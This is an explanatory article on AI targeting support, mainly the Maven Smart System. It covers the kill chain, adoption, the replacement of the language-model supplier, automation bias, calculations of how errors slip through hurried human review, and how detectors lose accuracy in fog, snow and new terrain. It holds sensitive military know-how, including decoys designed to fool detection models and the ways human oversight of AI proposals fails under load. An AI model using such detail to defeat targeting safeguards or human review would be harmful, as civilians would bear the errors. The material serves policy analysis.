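# AI targeting assistance and battlefield decision support under combat stress

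## What these systems do and what strains them

In military use, an AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives a person findings, target proposals or ranked options. The software does not itself fire, and a person decides whether to attack. Armies use such systems to search drone video and satellite images, match intercepted signals with places on a map, and work out which aircraft or gun could reach a target soonest. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting and command platform, which the data company Palantir builds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also lists Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments, and notes that these differ a good deal from one another.

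These systems all support the targeting cycle, which soldiers also call the kill chain. It runs from finding a possible target through checking, approval and strike to assessing the result. Extreme conditions are any mix of severe time pressure, danger, fatigue, degraded sensors or communications, enemy deception and more targets than staff can examine. They can disrupt any step, so it helps to know which people or systems carry out each one.

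### One target, from detection to assessment

Suppose a drone films a truck under a tarpaulin at the edge of a village, and the truck may carry a rocket launcher.

The first step is detection. A computer-vision model, a program that has learned from labelled pictures, processes the video and returns a box around the truck, a label ("launcher") and a score for how well the image fits the label. The box appears only if the score reaches a threshold that someone set beforehand. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the model miss more real launchers without anyone knowing. In Maven, the box is yellow and an analyst then confirms or corrects the label, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Detection can also start with a receiver that picks up the launcher crew's radio and gives a rough position.

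Next the software combines the detection with its other data on that spot, including the radio intercept, a radar track and last week's satellite image. The analyst has to judge whether these reports concern the same truck and whether they are independent. Two reports from the same drone video can look like separate evidence on a map, but they should count as one piece.

Identifying an object such as a launcher includes establishing whose it is, whether anyone still uses it, and who lives in the houses next to it. Software can retrieve records and compare the object's shape with known types, and a language model can summarize the file, but an analyst then has to decide on an answer. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of BBC reporting, describes language models helping US staff identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for their superiors.

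If an object is identified as an enemy launcher in use, an officer nominates it by adding it to a list of proposed targets and giving it a priority. Software can sort that list by rules the staff have set. A person may never review a target at the bottom, so the sorting partly determines which targets are considered.

To help the user choose a weapon, Maven's recommendation algorithm then ranks the available aircraft and other strike assets, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user must also consider the houses, because a bomb that reliably destroys the truck may bring down a wall on the people behind it.

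In the review that follows, a military lawyer advises whether the truck is a lawful target and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. A civilian harm mitigation team, where a headquarters has one, maps the civilian surroundings and proposes less harmful ways to strike. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves or rejects the strike. Software at this stage displays the file and can check the position against a list of protected sites. The time available varies widely. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put the lead time of the regular US cycle for planning air sorties at 72 hours, while a launcher about to drive off leaves only minutes.

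After a strike is approved, the software can format the order and send it to the firing unit, whose crew carries out the strike but can sometimes still abort it. Analysts then assess the damage by studying new video of the site to judge whether the launcher burned and whom else the blast hit. Software can show before-and-after images side by side. Staff with another target waiting will be tempted to skip the assessment, and if they do, a strike on a mislabeled target stays in the database as a success.

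A person acts at every step, but mostly on material that the previous step produced. For example, the commander may read a page about the drone video without ever seeing the video itself.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, starting with labelling drone imagery. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against its part in military AI, and Palantir took its place shortly afterwards. "Maven" is still the name of the wider programme, which includes models for automatic target recognition. The Maven Smart System is the platform where users see and act on those models' output, along with much else.

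The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, in a test that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say did not go especially well. By 2022 the corps had made it central to its targeting. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function. The contract was worth up to $480 million, and the Pentagon raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion in May 2025, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, which draws on Reuters reporting. The same article describes a March 2026 memo in which Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with its own long-term funding, by the end of September.

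In May 2025 the platform had a little over 20,000 users. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). If the two counts measure the same thing, about four in five users joined in that period, which included the 2026 war with Iran, when US forces relied on the platform heavily.

Those users get a single map. Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, fed its version from 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents used to arrive in incompatible formats, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Users can also select a detected object,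 compare strike options, order the attack and watch the effect without leaving the map.

The language model came later. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude onto classified networks, and Claude came to power Maven's text functions. Analysts can question the system in ordinary English, upload documents and ask about them, or build an assistant for a recurring task. A former technology chief of the programme also described models that find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intent. These interpretations are harder to check than a box around a truck, because an analyst can't confirm them by looking at the image again.

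It is only partly public which model does this work now. Anthropic would not drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a supply chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using its products. The department missed that deadline. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the label, and a spokesperson then told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, listed the replacements as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) such as Nvidia's Nemotron. People who build applications choose which model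 to use. Sankar's list gives no versions for the xAI, OpenAI and Google models and covers the whole department, so it remains unclear which model a given Maven user is working with.

Sankar also said that the switch had no operational impact, but he sells the platform, and other accounts give reason to doubt the claim. CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, a Reuters report from March, cites people who said that Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Claude and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official, said in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprint of a BBC story, that the months it took to remove Claude indicate that such models are "not just plug and play". A different model can also answer the same prompt differently,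 so analysts who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong have to learn where its replacement does, possibly in the middle of a campaign.

### The case for using them

Advocates argue that militaries collect more data than their analysts can examine, and that software can take over the gathering and leave people more time for judgement. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images, and the Pentagon collects far more than Maxar does. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody ever watched the footage. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalls in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his people were leaving a lot of information "on the floor" because they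 had too few analysts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that 97 percent of working time went on gathering data and 3 percent on analysing it.

The next argument is speed. A staff that needs a day to approve a target will miss one that moves, and the side that observes and decides faster acts first. An anonymous official credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in the speed of targeting and language models with a further fivefold increase. Sankar claimed a larger gain, saying that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and that one person can now do it in four hours. That comes to about 14 seconds of the person's time per strike. Advocates will see this as a reduction in drudgery, but it also leaves very little time to think about any one target, unless other people do that elsewhere in the cycle.

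The figure advocates repeat most is about staffing. In exercises, XVIII Airborne Corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, widely regarded as the most efficient in US history, with about 20 people where the earlier cell had more than 2,000. However, this compares exercises with a war, and it measures output. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or quality of judgement, but CSIS gives figures only for speed, scale and staffing, and none for how often the targets were right.

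The strongest argument for machine advice may be that human staffs make mistakes too. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point to the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US attack on the Kunduz hospital in 2015, which large staffs carried out in error despite careful procedures. Software does not need sleep, and it may notice an anomaly that a tired analyst would miss. Critics of machine advice have to compare it with those staffs rather than with an ideal officer who has unlimited time.

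### Support, semi-autonomy and autonomy

A decision-support system produces a message for a person. A semi-autonomous weapon can act physically, but under the US directive on autonomy in weapons it should, once activated, engage only targets that an operator has selected. One example is a missile that homes on the one aircraft a pilot has locked on to. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further human choice. Landmines have long done this crudely. In the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of the 1980s, autonomy is a setting that crews can turn on or off, and when it is on, the systems can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically.

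Maven is decision support by these definitions. Palantir says that humans select and approve the targets. David Deptula, the retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it.

Human approval is a real decision only if the operator would refuse a bad proposal. To do that, the operator needs evidence from outside the proposal, time to examine it and the authority to say no. An operator who receives a proposal every few seconds, each with a suitable weapon already attached, may approve wrong proposals as readily as right ones. In that case the system's proposals determine which targets are struck, and the operator's approval only delays the strikes. Whether this happens depends on the workload at the time, so it cannot be judged from a description of the software.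 The same system can be decision support when the workload is light and close to an autonomous weapon when it is heavy.

A commander who has set the area, the types of target and the list of protected sites has exercised a good deal of judgement before any proposal appears. That may be enough for shooting down rockets over an empty sea, but in a town the safety of this approach depends entirely on the criteria and the data being right that day.

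### What strains the software and the crew

Lack of time is the most obvious strain. When a rocket launcher is about to move or has already fired, a second check is the easiest step to skip because nobody notices its absence. Danger and fatigue affect the people but not the model. An analyst checking the model's output at four in the morning may have been awake for twenty hours and be within range of the same rockets.

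Degraded sensing and communications affect the system before they affect its operators. Smoke, cloud and dust can hide a truck from its sensors. Jamming drowns a radio or satellite-navigation signal in noise, and spoofing replaces it with a false one that the receiver accepts. When a data link fails, the map may keep showing the last known position, and an old position looks the same as a new one unless the display marks the age of each report.

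Deception differs from bad weather because the enemy adapts. An enemy can place an inflatable launcher in an empty field to draw a strike, or hide a real launcher under the tarpaulin of a farm truck. If the enemy learns what the detection model responds to, they can design decoys to fool the model instead of a human observer.

Saturation is an attack or workload so large that a system or its crew cannot handle every item in time. It can come from a mass of incoming drones, or from a headquarters' own software when it produces more proposals than the staff can check. In the second case, the overload that advocates want to relieve moves from the people who watch video to the people who approve strikes. The strains also make one another worse. Jamming, for example, makes detections less certain, and the doubtful ones need more human checking just when there is least time for it.

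Four terms describe what can then go wrong, and two of them concern the crew. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing something because the machine gave no warning. For example, an analyst approves a target labeled "launcher" that a second look would have shown to be a water tanker. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's correct advice. For example, after three false alarms in a week, a base commander ignores a correct warning of rockets, which then land.

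The other two concern what goes into the software. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, as when a model trained on trucks in desert sun has to find trucks under snow. Stale data is a record that was once right but no longer matches the place or person it describes. For example, a file may list a house as a militia office even though the militia moved out last year and a family now rents it.

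A remedy for one of these problems does not fix the others. More training pictures may fix the problem with snow, but they do not help the family, because the model can recognise the house perfectly while the file is still wrong. A commander who responds to automation bias by telling crews to distrust the machine may cause algorithm aversion instead.

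## Calculating how errors pass through a hurried review

Four short calculations show how a wrong proposal can get past a competent staff. They use round numbers to make the mechanism easy to see, and they don't describe any real system.

### Rare targets and false reports

Suppose drones film 10,000 objects, 200 of which are real targets. In good conditions, the detector finds 90% of the real targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800 objects. That produces 180 true reports and 490 false ones. Now suppose smoke and jamming cut the detection rate to 60% and raise the false-alarm rate to 10%.

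| | Good conditions | Bad conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real targets reported | 180 | 120 |
| Real targets missed | 20 | 80 |
| False reports | 490 | 980 |
| Reports to review | 670 | 1,100 |
| Share of reports that are right | 27% | 11% |

These shares depend heavily on how rare targets are. If 2,000 of the 10,000 objects were real targets, the same detector in good conditions would produce 1,800 true reports and 400 false ones, and 82% would be right. A detector can therefore look excellent on a test range full of tanks and poor over a town, with no change in the software. (This assumes that the two error rates stay fixed whatever the mix of objects, which is generous to the detector if the town also contains things it never saw in training.)

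In combat, reviewers therefore get more work when conditions are worst. Bad conditions produce 64% more reports, and a smaller share of them are correct. Reviewers may then start to ignore the reports. In intensive care, according to *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value*, 80 to 99% of alarms are false and staff learn to disregard them. In smoke, 89% of the detector's reports are false, which is within that range. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how designers set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing critical events, and how the resulting false alarms make operators slower and less willing to respond.

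A commander can require a second sensor to confirm each report before anyone acts on it. If that sensor is as accurate as the first in good conditions and its errors are independent, 162 true reports and about 25 false ones remain, so 87% of the remaining reports are correct. The second check takes time and raises the number of missed targets from 20 to 38.

### Minutes per target

An illustrative staff of 20 reviewers working 12 hours each has 14,400 minutes in total. That allows 14.4 minutes per target if there are 1,000 targets, or 2.9 minutes if there are 5,000. Real reviewers would have less time, because the calculation leaves out meals, handover briefings and phone calls. If two people must review every target, each has 1.4 minutes per target in the 5,000-target case.

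*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) offers a way to estimate how much the lost time matters. The paper is about office workers who check AI drafts, and it borrows a formula from search theory. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/T), where T is the average time it takes to find one. With the T of 5 minutes used in the paper's worked example, a reviewer with 14.4 minutes would find 94% of errors, and a reviewer with 2.9 minutes would find 44%.

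Suppose one proposal in ten is wrong. With 1,000 targets, there are 100 errors, and about 6 get through review. With 5,000 targets, there are 500 errors, and about 281 get through. Five times as many targets produce about fifty times as many undetected errors, because the staff face more errors and catch a smaller share of them.

A sensible staff would clear a lone launcher in the desert in seconds and spend the time saved on a building in a town, which would reduce the damage considerably. But triage only works if doubtful proposals look doubtful, and a file that wrongly lists a family's house as a militia office may look sound. The formula also assumes that people who keep looking at the evidence will eventually see the error. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites experiments in which participants opened enough information to show that the software was wrong but followed it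 anyway.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, calls for operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. If that means four reviews per target, 20 reviewers handling 5,000 targets would have 43 seconds for each review. Restoring 14.4 minutes per target would take 100 reviewers. A headquarters that adopts this rule without limiting the number of targets or adding staff will have reviewers who approve targets hurriedly.

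### When reviewers stop checking

Reviewers may not check an AI's advice even when they have time. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right. In five experiments, 731 participants solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. They followed wrong advice less often when its explanation was easier to check, or when a correct answer paid more.

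In Lijo's model, checking saves time overall only if the software's error rate exceeds T/(c − R), where R is the minutes it takes to repair an error the reviewer finds and c is the minutes someone loses later if the reviewer misses it. With T at 5, R at 10 and c at 600 minutes, the break-even rate is 0.85%. With the same values, a reviewer whose software is wrong 10% of the time should check each item for about 12 minutes.

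If that reviewer comes under fire and every minute becomes ten times as valuable, preventing the same missed error justifies only 60 minutes of delay. The break-even rate rises to 10%, and the best checking time falls from 12 minutes to zero, even though the reviewer is no less diligent and the software is no more reliable. A mistaken strike mainly harms the people in the house, and the reviewer takes that harm into account only if somebody investigates the strike and reports back.

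In this model, as long as checking is worth the time, a reviewer who checks optimally lets errors through at the break-even rate, however good the software is. If an upgrade cuts the software's error rate from 10% to 2%, the reviewer saves about 8 minutes per item but still passes 0.85% of items with an undetected error. A commander who uses the saved time to process more targets will therefore make more mistakes in total. The share of items passed with an error falls only when the software's error rate drops below break-even. Proving that it has would take, in this example, 352 consecutive audited items of the same kind without an error, and a staff that moved from desert to city would have to start counting again.

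These calculations assume that reviewers know the error rate. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who believes the software is ten times as reliable as it is will save about 12 minutes per item and pass ten times as many errors. He tested this on AI reviewers, not people. When he told the reviewer that the drafting model made errors a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs. It missed none when it was given the true rate.

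Research on people supports this and suggests that good software makes the problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Part of the reason may be that errors become rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from visual search experiments, in which people look for an item such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag. When targets were rare, searchers could still tell them from other items about as well, but they leaned strongly towards answering "absent". The available data showed no advantage for professionals over novices. Small studies reported larger effects, so the average may be inflated, and applying these results to an officer looking for a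 rare bad file is an inference.

If the inference holds, one possible remedy is for a headquarters to plant bad proposals in its own review queue and withdraw them before anyone fires. Airports do something similar when they insert fictitious threat images among scanned bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered known targets through a letter-search task and found that people then missed fewer of the real ones. The benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones, so planted water tankers would probably not teach reviewers to notice a file that is two years out of date.

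Training alone looks like a weak remedy. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, concluded that people, including experts, monitor automation less when other tasks compete for their attention, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. This is compatible with the finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people respond to the effort and reward of checking, provided that an instruction to be vigilant changes neither. Putting the original video and the date of the last record next to the proposal does reduce the effort.

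### Checks that fail together

Armies usually answer worries about a single hurried reviewer by pointing to the number of people who look at a target. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each miss 20% of errors, for example, and their misses are independent, then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of errors get past all three.

Now suppose that in 10% of cases all three readers fail together because they read the same wrong record. Each still misses 20% of errors overall, so in the other 90% of cases each must miss about 11%. The share of errors that gets through is 10% plus 0.9 × 0.11³, or about 10.1%. Out of 1,000 wrong proposals, 101 now pass instead of 8, though each reader is as careful as before. A fourth reader of the same record would lower the figure only to 10.0%. Even if the shared failure occurs in just 1% of cases, 1.7% of errors get through, about twice the rate when readers fail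 independently.

The 10% is an assumption, and nobody can work out the true figure from an organisation chart. But the mechanism is plausible. If the address file is out of date, the analyst, the lawyer and the commander can all do their jobs properly and still approve the wrong house. To catch the error, someone has to check a source that doesn't derive from the file, such as fresh video of who goes in and out.

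Adding people can also reduce each person's effort. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes experiments in which people checked automated decisions in a simulated chemical plant. Each person checked less when working in a pair, and in one study a pair together did not check significantly more decisions than one person alone. Becker and colleagues call the evidence on using two people to search for rare visual targets inconclusive.

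### The firing threshold and the cost of delay

Whoever decides whether to fire on an approaching aircraft must do so on imperfect evidence. Let p be the probability that the aircraft is hostile, F the loss from shooting it down if it is harmless, and M the loss from holding fire if it is hostile. Firing has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F and holding fire has an expected loss of p × M, so firing minimises expected loss when p exceeds F/(F + M).

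If missing an attacker and firing on a non-attacker are equally bad, the crew should fire when the probability that the target is an attacker exceeds 50%. In this illustrative calculation, the threshold falls to 25% if missing an attacker is three times as bad, and to 10% if it is nine times as bad. A crew protecting a crowded barracks can therefore reasonably fire on evidence that would not justify a shot from an empty outpost.

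The rule gives an uncomfortable result for the detector from the first calculation. In smoke, 11% of the detector's reports are right, just above the 10% threshold. A crew that followed the rule would fire on all 1,100 reports, and 980 of the shots would be wrongful. Under the rule, this is still the better choice, because holding fire would let through 120 attackers, each treated as nine times as bad as a wrongful shot.

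That result depends on several assumptions. The rule assigns no harm to correct decisions and puts F and M on one scale, although strangers may suffer F while the crew and its comrades suffer M. A frightened crew may overestimate M. Blame may have the opposite effect, since Kahn and colleagues note that people condemn harmful inaction less than harmful action even when the outcomes are equal. The rule also needs the actual probability that an object is hostile. A detector's score for an image is not that probability, because it doesn't account for how rare hostile objects are.

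Above all, the rule offers only two options, but crews can often wait and look again. Suppose a missed attacker is nine times as bad as a wrongful shot, 27% of reports are right, and one more look would settle the question. If F is the loss from a wrongful shot, firing now has an expected loss of 0.73F. Waiting loses something only if the aircraft is hostile and uses the delay to get through. Waiting is therefore better if the chance that a real attacker gets through during the delay is below about 30%.

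Much of the dispute over speed is about the chance that a launcher will fire while a staff is still checking. Advocates of speed are right that this chance can be high and that people die when it happens. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who want more review, accept that faster decisions can give a decisive advantage against a strong opponent. Machine advice can also improve judgement while saving time. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) found that an imperfect aid made people quicker and more accurate in a simulated search for a hostile ship, though giving a reason for its advice added little. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure hurt pathologists' performance less when they had AI advice, but also made them rely on the advice more, which is dangerous when the advice is wrong.

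The argument that delay gets people killed is much weaker for targets that stay put. A warehouse will still be there tomorrow, so an extra hour of checking does little harm unless the enemy is about to use what is inside. Haste can also make a mistake more harmful. In an example that Rosen and Anderson-Samways construct, a target prepares to move, so the staff must use whatever aircraft is already overhead, and its bomb has a larger blast radius than the one they would have picked. Anyone arguing against delay therefore has to make the case for each target, with some estimate of how long it will stay and what it could do in the meantime. Thousands of strikes in a campaign's opening days (the kind of tempo that Kahn and colleagues associate with Maven in the war against Iran) will include both launchers and warehouses, and a staff that rushes all of them gives up checks on the warehouses for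 very little benefit.

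## Technical tests of recognition and navigation in bad conditions

The calculations so far took the detector's error rates as given. Testers measure those rates on images whose correct labels they already know, and the results depend heavily on which images they choose. An error rate measured over desert in June can be badly wrong over snow in February, and the confidence score next to the detection box may hardly change.

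### From pixels to a score

A digital picture of the truck under the tarpaulin is a grid of numbers giving each pixel's brightness and colour. The detector multiplies and adds these numbers in many layers. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger combinations such as a row of wheels. The last layer produces many candidate boxes, each with a raw score for every label the model has learned. A formula converts these scores to a scale from 0 to 1, and the software then discards duplicate boxes and any that score below the threshold.

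Softmax, a common formula, gives label i a score of e^(zᵢ) / Σe^(zⱼ), where z is the raw score and the sum runs over all the labels. Suppose a model has three labels, with raw scores of 4 for "launcher", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "background". The score for "launcher" is then 54.6/58.3, or 94%.

This formula doesn't check whether the object is any of those three things. If it is a water tanker and the model has no such label, the three scores still add up to 100%, and a long vehicle with a cylinder on top could easily come out as 94% launcher. Some detectors score each label separately, so every label can score low for a strange object, though this isn't guaranteed. Training can also inflate the scores, because pushing the raw scores further apart improves the training result even after the label is right. Doubling the raw scores to 8, 2 and 0 raises the score for "launcher" to 99.7% without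 changing the ranking of the labels.

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that 90% of detections with a score of 90% are correct. To test this, engineers group detections by score, compare each group's average score with the share that were right, and average the gaps. Suppose a model makes 1,000 detections over desert with an average score of 90%, and 900 are right. Over snow, it makes another 1,000 with an average score of 85%, but only 400 are right. The gap grows from zero to 45 points. An analyst who learned in the desert to trust high scores would be wrong most of the time over snow.

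Engineers can reduce overconfidence by dividing all the raw scores by a constant. Dividing by 2 in the example above lowers the launcher's score from 94% to 74%. But they have to fit that constant on labelled pictures, and a headquarters that has just moved to a new country may have no labelled pictures from there.

The US advocacy group ARI argued in April 2026 that a targeting algorithm moved to a new environment will produce confident but wrong outputs, and that neither operators nor the system can reliably notice in time. ARI gives no test figures, and "will" is probably too strong, but the arithmetic shows how this can happen. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) offers some support from road traffic, where both detections and confidence were least stable in night-time driving scenes.

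### Fog, snow and darkness

In a standard model of haze, an object's contrast falls with distance as e^(−βd), where d is the distance and β measures how thick the haze is. If half the contrast remains at 500 metres, a sixteenth remains at 2 kilometres. A drone can get a better picture by flying closer, but this increases its risk of being shot down.

Researchers test detectors in fog by adding artificial fog to clear photographs or by collecting real foggy ones. Artificial fog leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, so any loss of accuracy must come from the fog. Real fog, however, is patchy and wets the lens. *AegisBench* (2026), a study of finding people in aerial search-and-rescue images, describes the limits of earlier tests. One rescue dataset included added fog, snow, ice and motion blur, but only as a single check without graded levels of severity. Another benchmark, HazyDet, pairs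 synthetic haze with real foggy drone photographs, but it covers general objects rather than focusing on people.

Tests of detecting drones from the ground have a larger gap. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reviews benchmarks whose recordings were all made in clear air, including those made at night. A detector could rank first on such a benchmark without ever having processed a foggy image. The paper also examines whether training on foggy images, an obvious remedy, makes detection worse in clear sky.

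Snow can change how an object looks as well as obscure it. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) compared several detection methods on drone images in haze, fog and snow. In a scene with both snow and fog, every method missed the buses, including the paper's own. The paper attributes this to snow lying on the vehicles, which made them look too different from the buses the models had learned. Removing the fog from the image would not have fixed that difference. This was one illustrative scene, so it shows that detection can fail this way but gives little indication of how often.

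In the road study's examples, the detector still found the main types of vehicle in fog and became more selective in rain. At night it found a nearby vehicle but missed pedestrians and buses around it. This result may not apply to drones, which film people from above rather than from the side. If it did, the failure would be dangerous, because the analyst would see a box around the truck but none around the people next to it.

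Infrared and radar help Maven see through clouds, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. An infrared camera picks out a warm engine at night, but around dawn and dusk a parked truck can be hard to distinguish from the ground because they are at nearly the same temperature. Radar works in darkness and through cloud, but its images are grainy and the same truck can look quite different from another angle. A model trained on ordinary photographs needs new training data for either type of image.

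### New terrain and changed equipment

A recognition model can lose much of its accuracy in a new country. *Point, click, destroy* (2026) reviews *Project Maven*, a history of the Maven programme by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. According to the review, the programme's models had a 70% success rate in Afghanistan but 30% in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. A model trained on Afghan video may have partly learned to find dark shapes on a yellow background, and nobody would have noticed in Afghanistan because that method worked there.

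The earliest versions made stranger mistakes. In Somalia in 2017 they labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan the next year they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. A person can dismiss a flying school bus at a glance, but it is harder to dismiss a rock labelled as a building, and harder still to dismiss a farm truck labelled as a military one. The number of absurd errors can therefore fall much faster than the number of dangerous ones.

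When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the algorithms had not yet adapted to snow or to tanks. Manson says in the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that US staff gathered more satellite imagery and had technology companies retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long column of tanks on the road to Kyiv. The software then began to find targets. So a well-resourced army can quickly reduce the problem of distribution shift, at least for large vehicles in the open.

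Training and selecting algorithms takes a lot of work, though. The review says that training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and that Maven's staff narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for Ukraine. War also keeps changing what the algorithms have to recognise. They had difficulty with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off, and a wreck still classified as a tank may be struck again.

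Sometimes the data does not exist. When Maven's staff tried to build an algorithm for hunting submarines, they found that the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission. Artificial images can fill such gaps. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) used an image generator to show military vehicles in muddy fields, dust storms and snow, with blur and night-vision effects. These images cover only the conditions a designer thinks to request, so they would leave out a tank without a turret unless someone asked for one.

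### The published figures for Maven

In the most quoted figures, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and analysts working with XVIII Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* took these figures from a Bloomberg report of February 2024. An article on Nordot, also citing Bloomberg, says that the task was identifying a tank and that Maven's figure fell to 30% in snow. The tests date from early 2024 at the latest, so they should not be taken to represent the system that US forces used against Iran in 2026.

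Even for its date, the comparison doesn't show how well people and software perform together. Suppose the software detects 60% of the tanks, an analyst detects 84%, and their misses are independent. If the analyst searches the whole image and also checks the software's boxes, together they miss 16% × 40%, or about 6%, of the tanks and find 94%. If the analyst looks only inside the boxes, they find 60% × 84%, or about 50%, which is far worse than the analyst alone. Busy staff will drift towards checking only the boxes, because the software saves time by letting them skip the rest of the image.

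Two earlier figures for Maven seem to conflict, but both may be right. A week into its first combat trials, at the end of 2017, the algorithm recognised people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which cites Defense One. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, says that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. The places or versions may have differed, but both figures could also be true of the same software, because "accuracy" can refer either to the share of real objects found or to the share of detections that are correct. If there are 100 real objects, and a detector finds 80 of them and also flags 100 rocks and clouds, it has found 80% of the objects, but 56% of its detections are wrong.

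*Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven's deployment in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. Over an area 10 kilometres square, that is 1,000. As an illustration, suppose the area held 50 real vehicles and the software found 60% of them, though that rate may come from a different version. Analysts would then have 30 correct detections among 1,030, and one person spending 15 seconds on each would need more than four hours to check them all. Maven supplied Ukraine with more than 260 possible targets on its best day, so analysts did find real targets among the false ones.

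Public statements about later versions of Maven are mostly about speed. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image analysis in 2023, claims "high accuracy" in its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Its then director, Frank Whitworth, told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that the best measure of a year's progress was how quickly the models run, and that the delay had shrunk by 80% in a year. He was giving an unclassified answer, and the agency may well have accuracy figures that it doesn't publish. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) reported the start of a scheme to assess models for robustness and reliability. By 2025 NGA had accredited two models, one of them Maven's, according to MeriTalk. Accreditation shows that a model passed, but to use it well in snow, a commander would also need its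 miss rate and false-alarm rate in snow.

### Small targets and poor video

Whitworth compared NGA's task with that of an airport passport gate, where a face fills about 80% of the picture. A target photographed from space fills about 0.02%. In a 10-million-pixel image, that is 2,000 pixels, or a patch about 45 pixels across. If the sender has to halve the image's width and height because the link is weak, 500 pixels remain. Halving them again leaves 125 pixels in a patch about 11 pixels across, where a launcher and a water tanker can look the same.

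Compression further degrades the image even when its size stays the same. Video software reduces data by discarding fine texture and sending mainly the changes from one frame to the next. When part of the signal is lost, old blocks of the image can stay on the screen or smear across it, and a detector will process them as if they were current.

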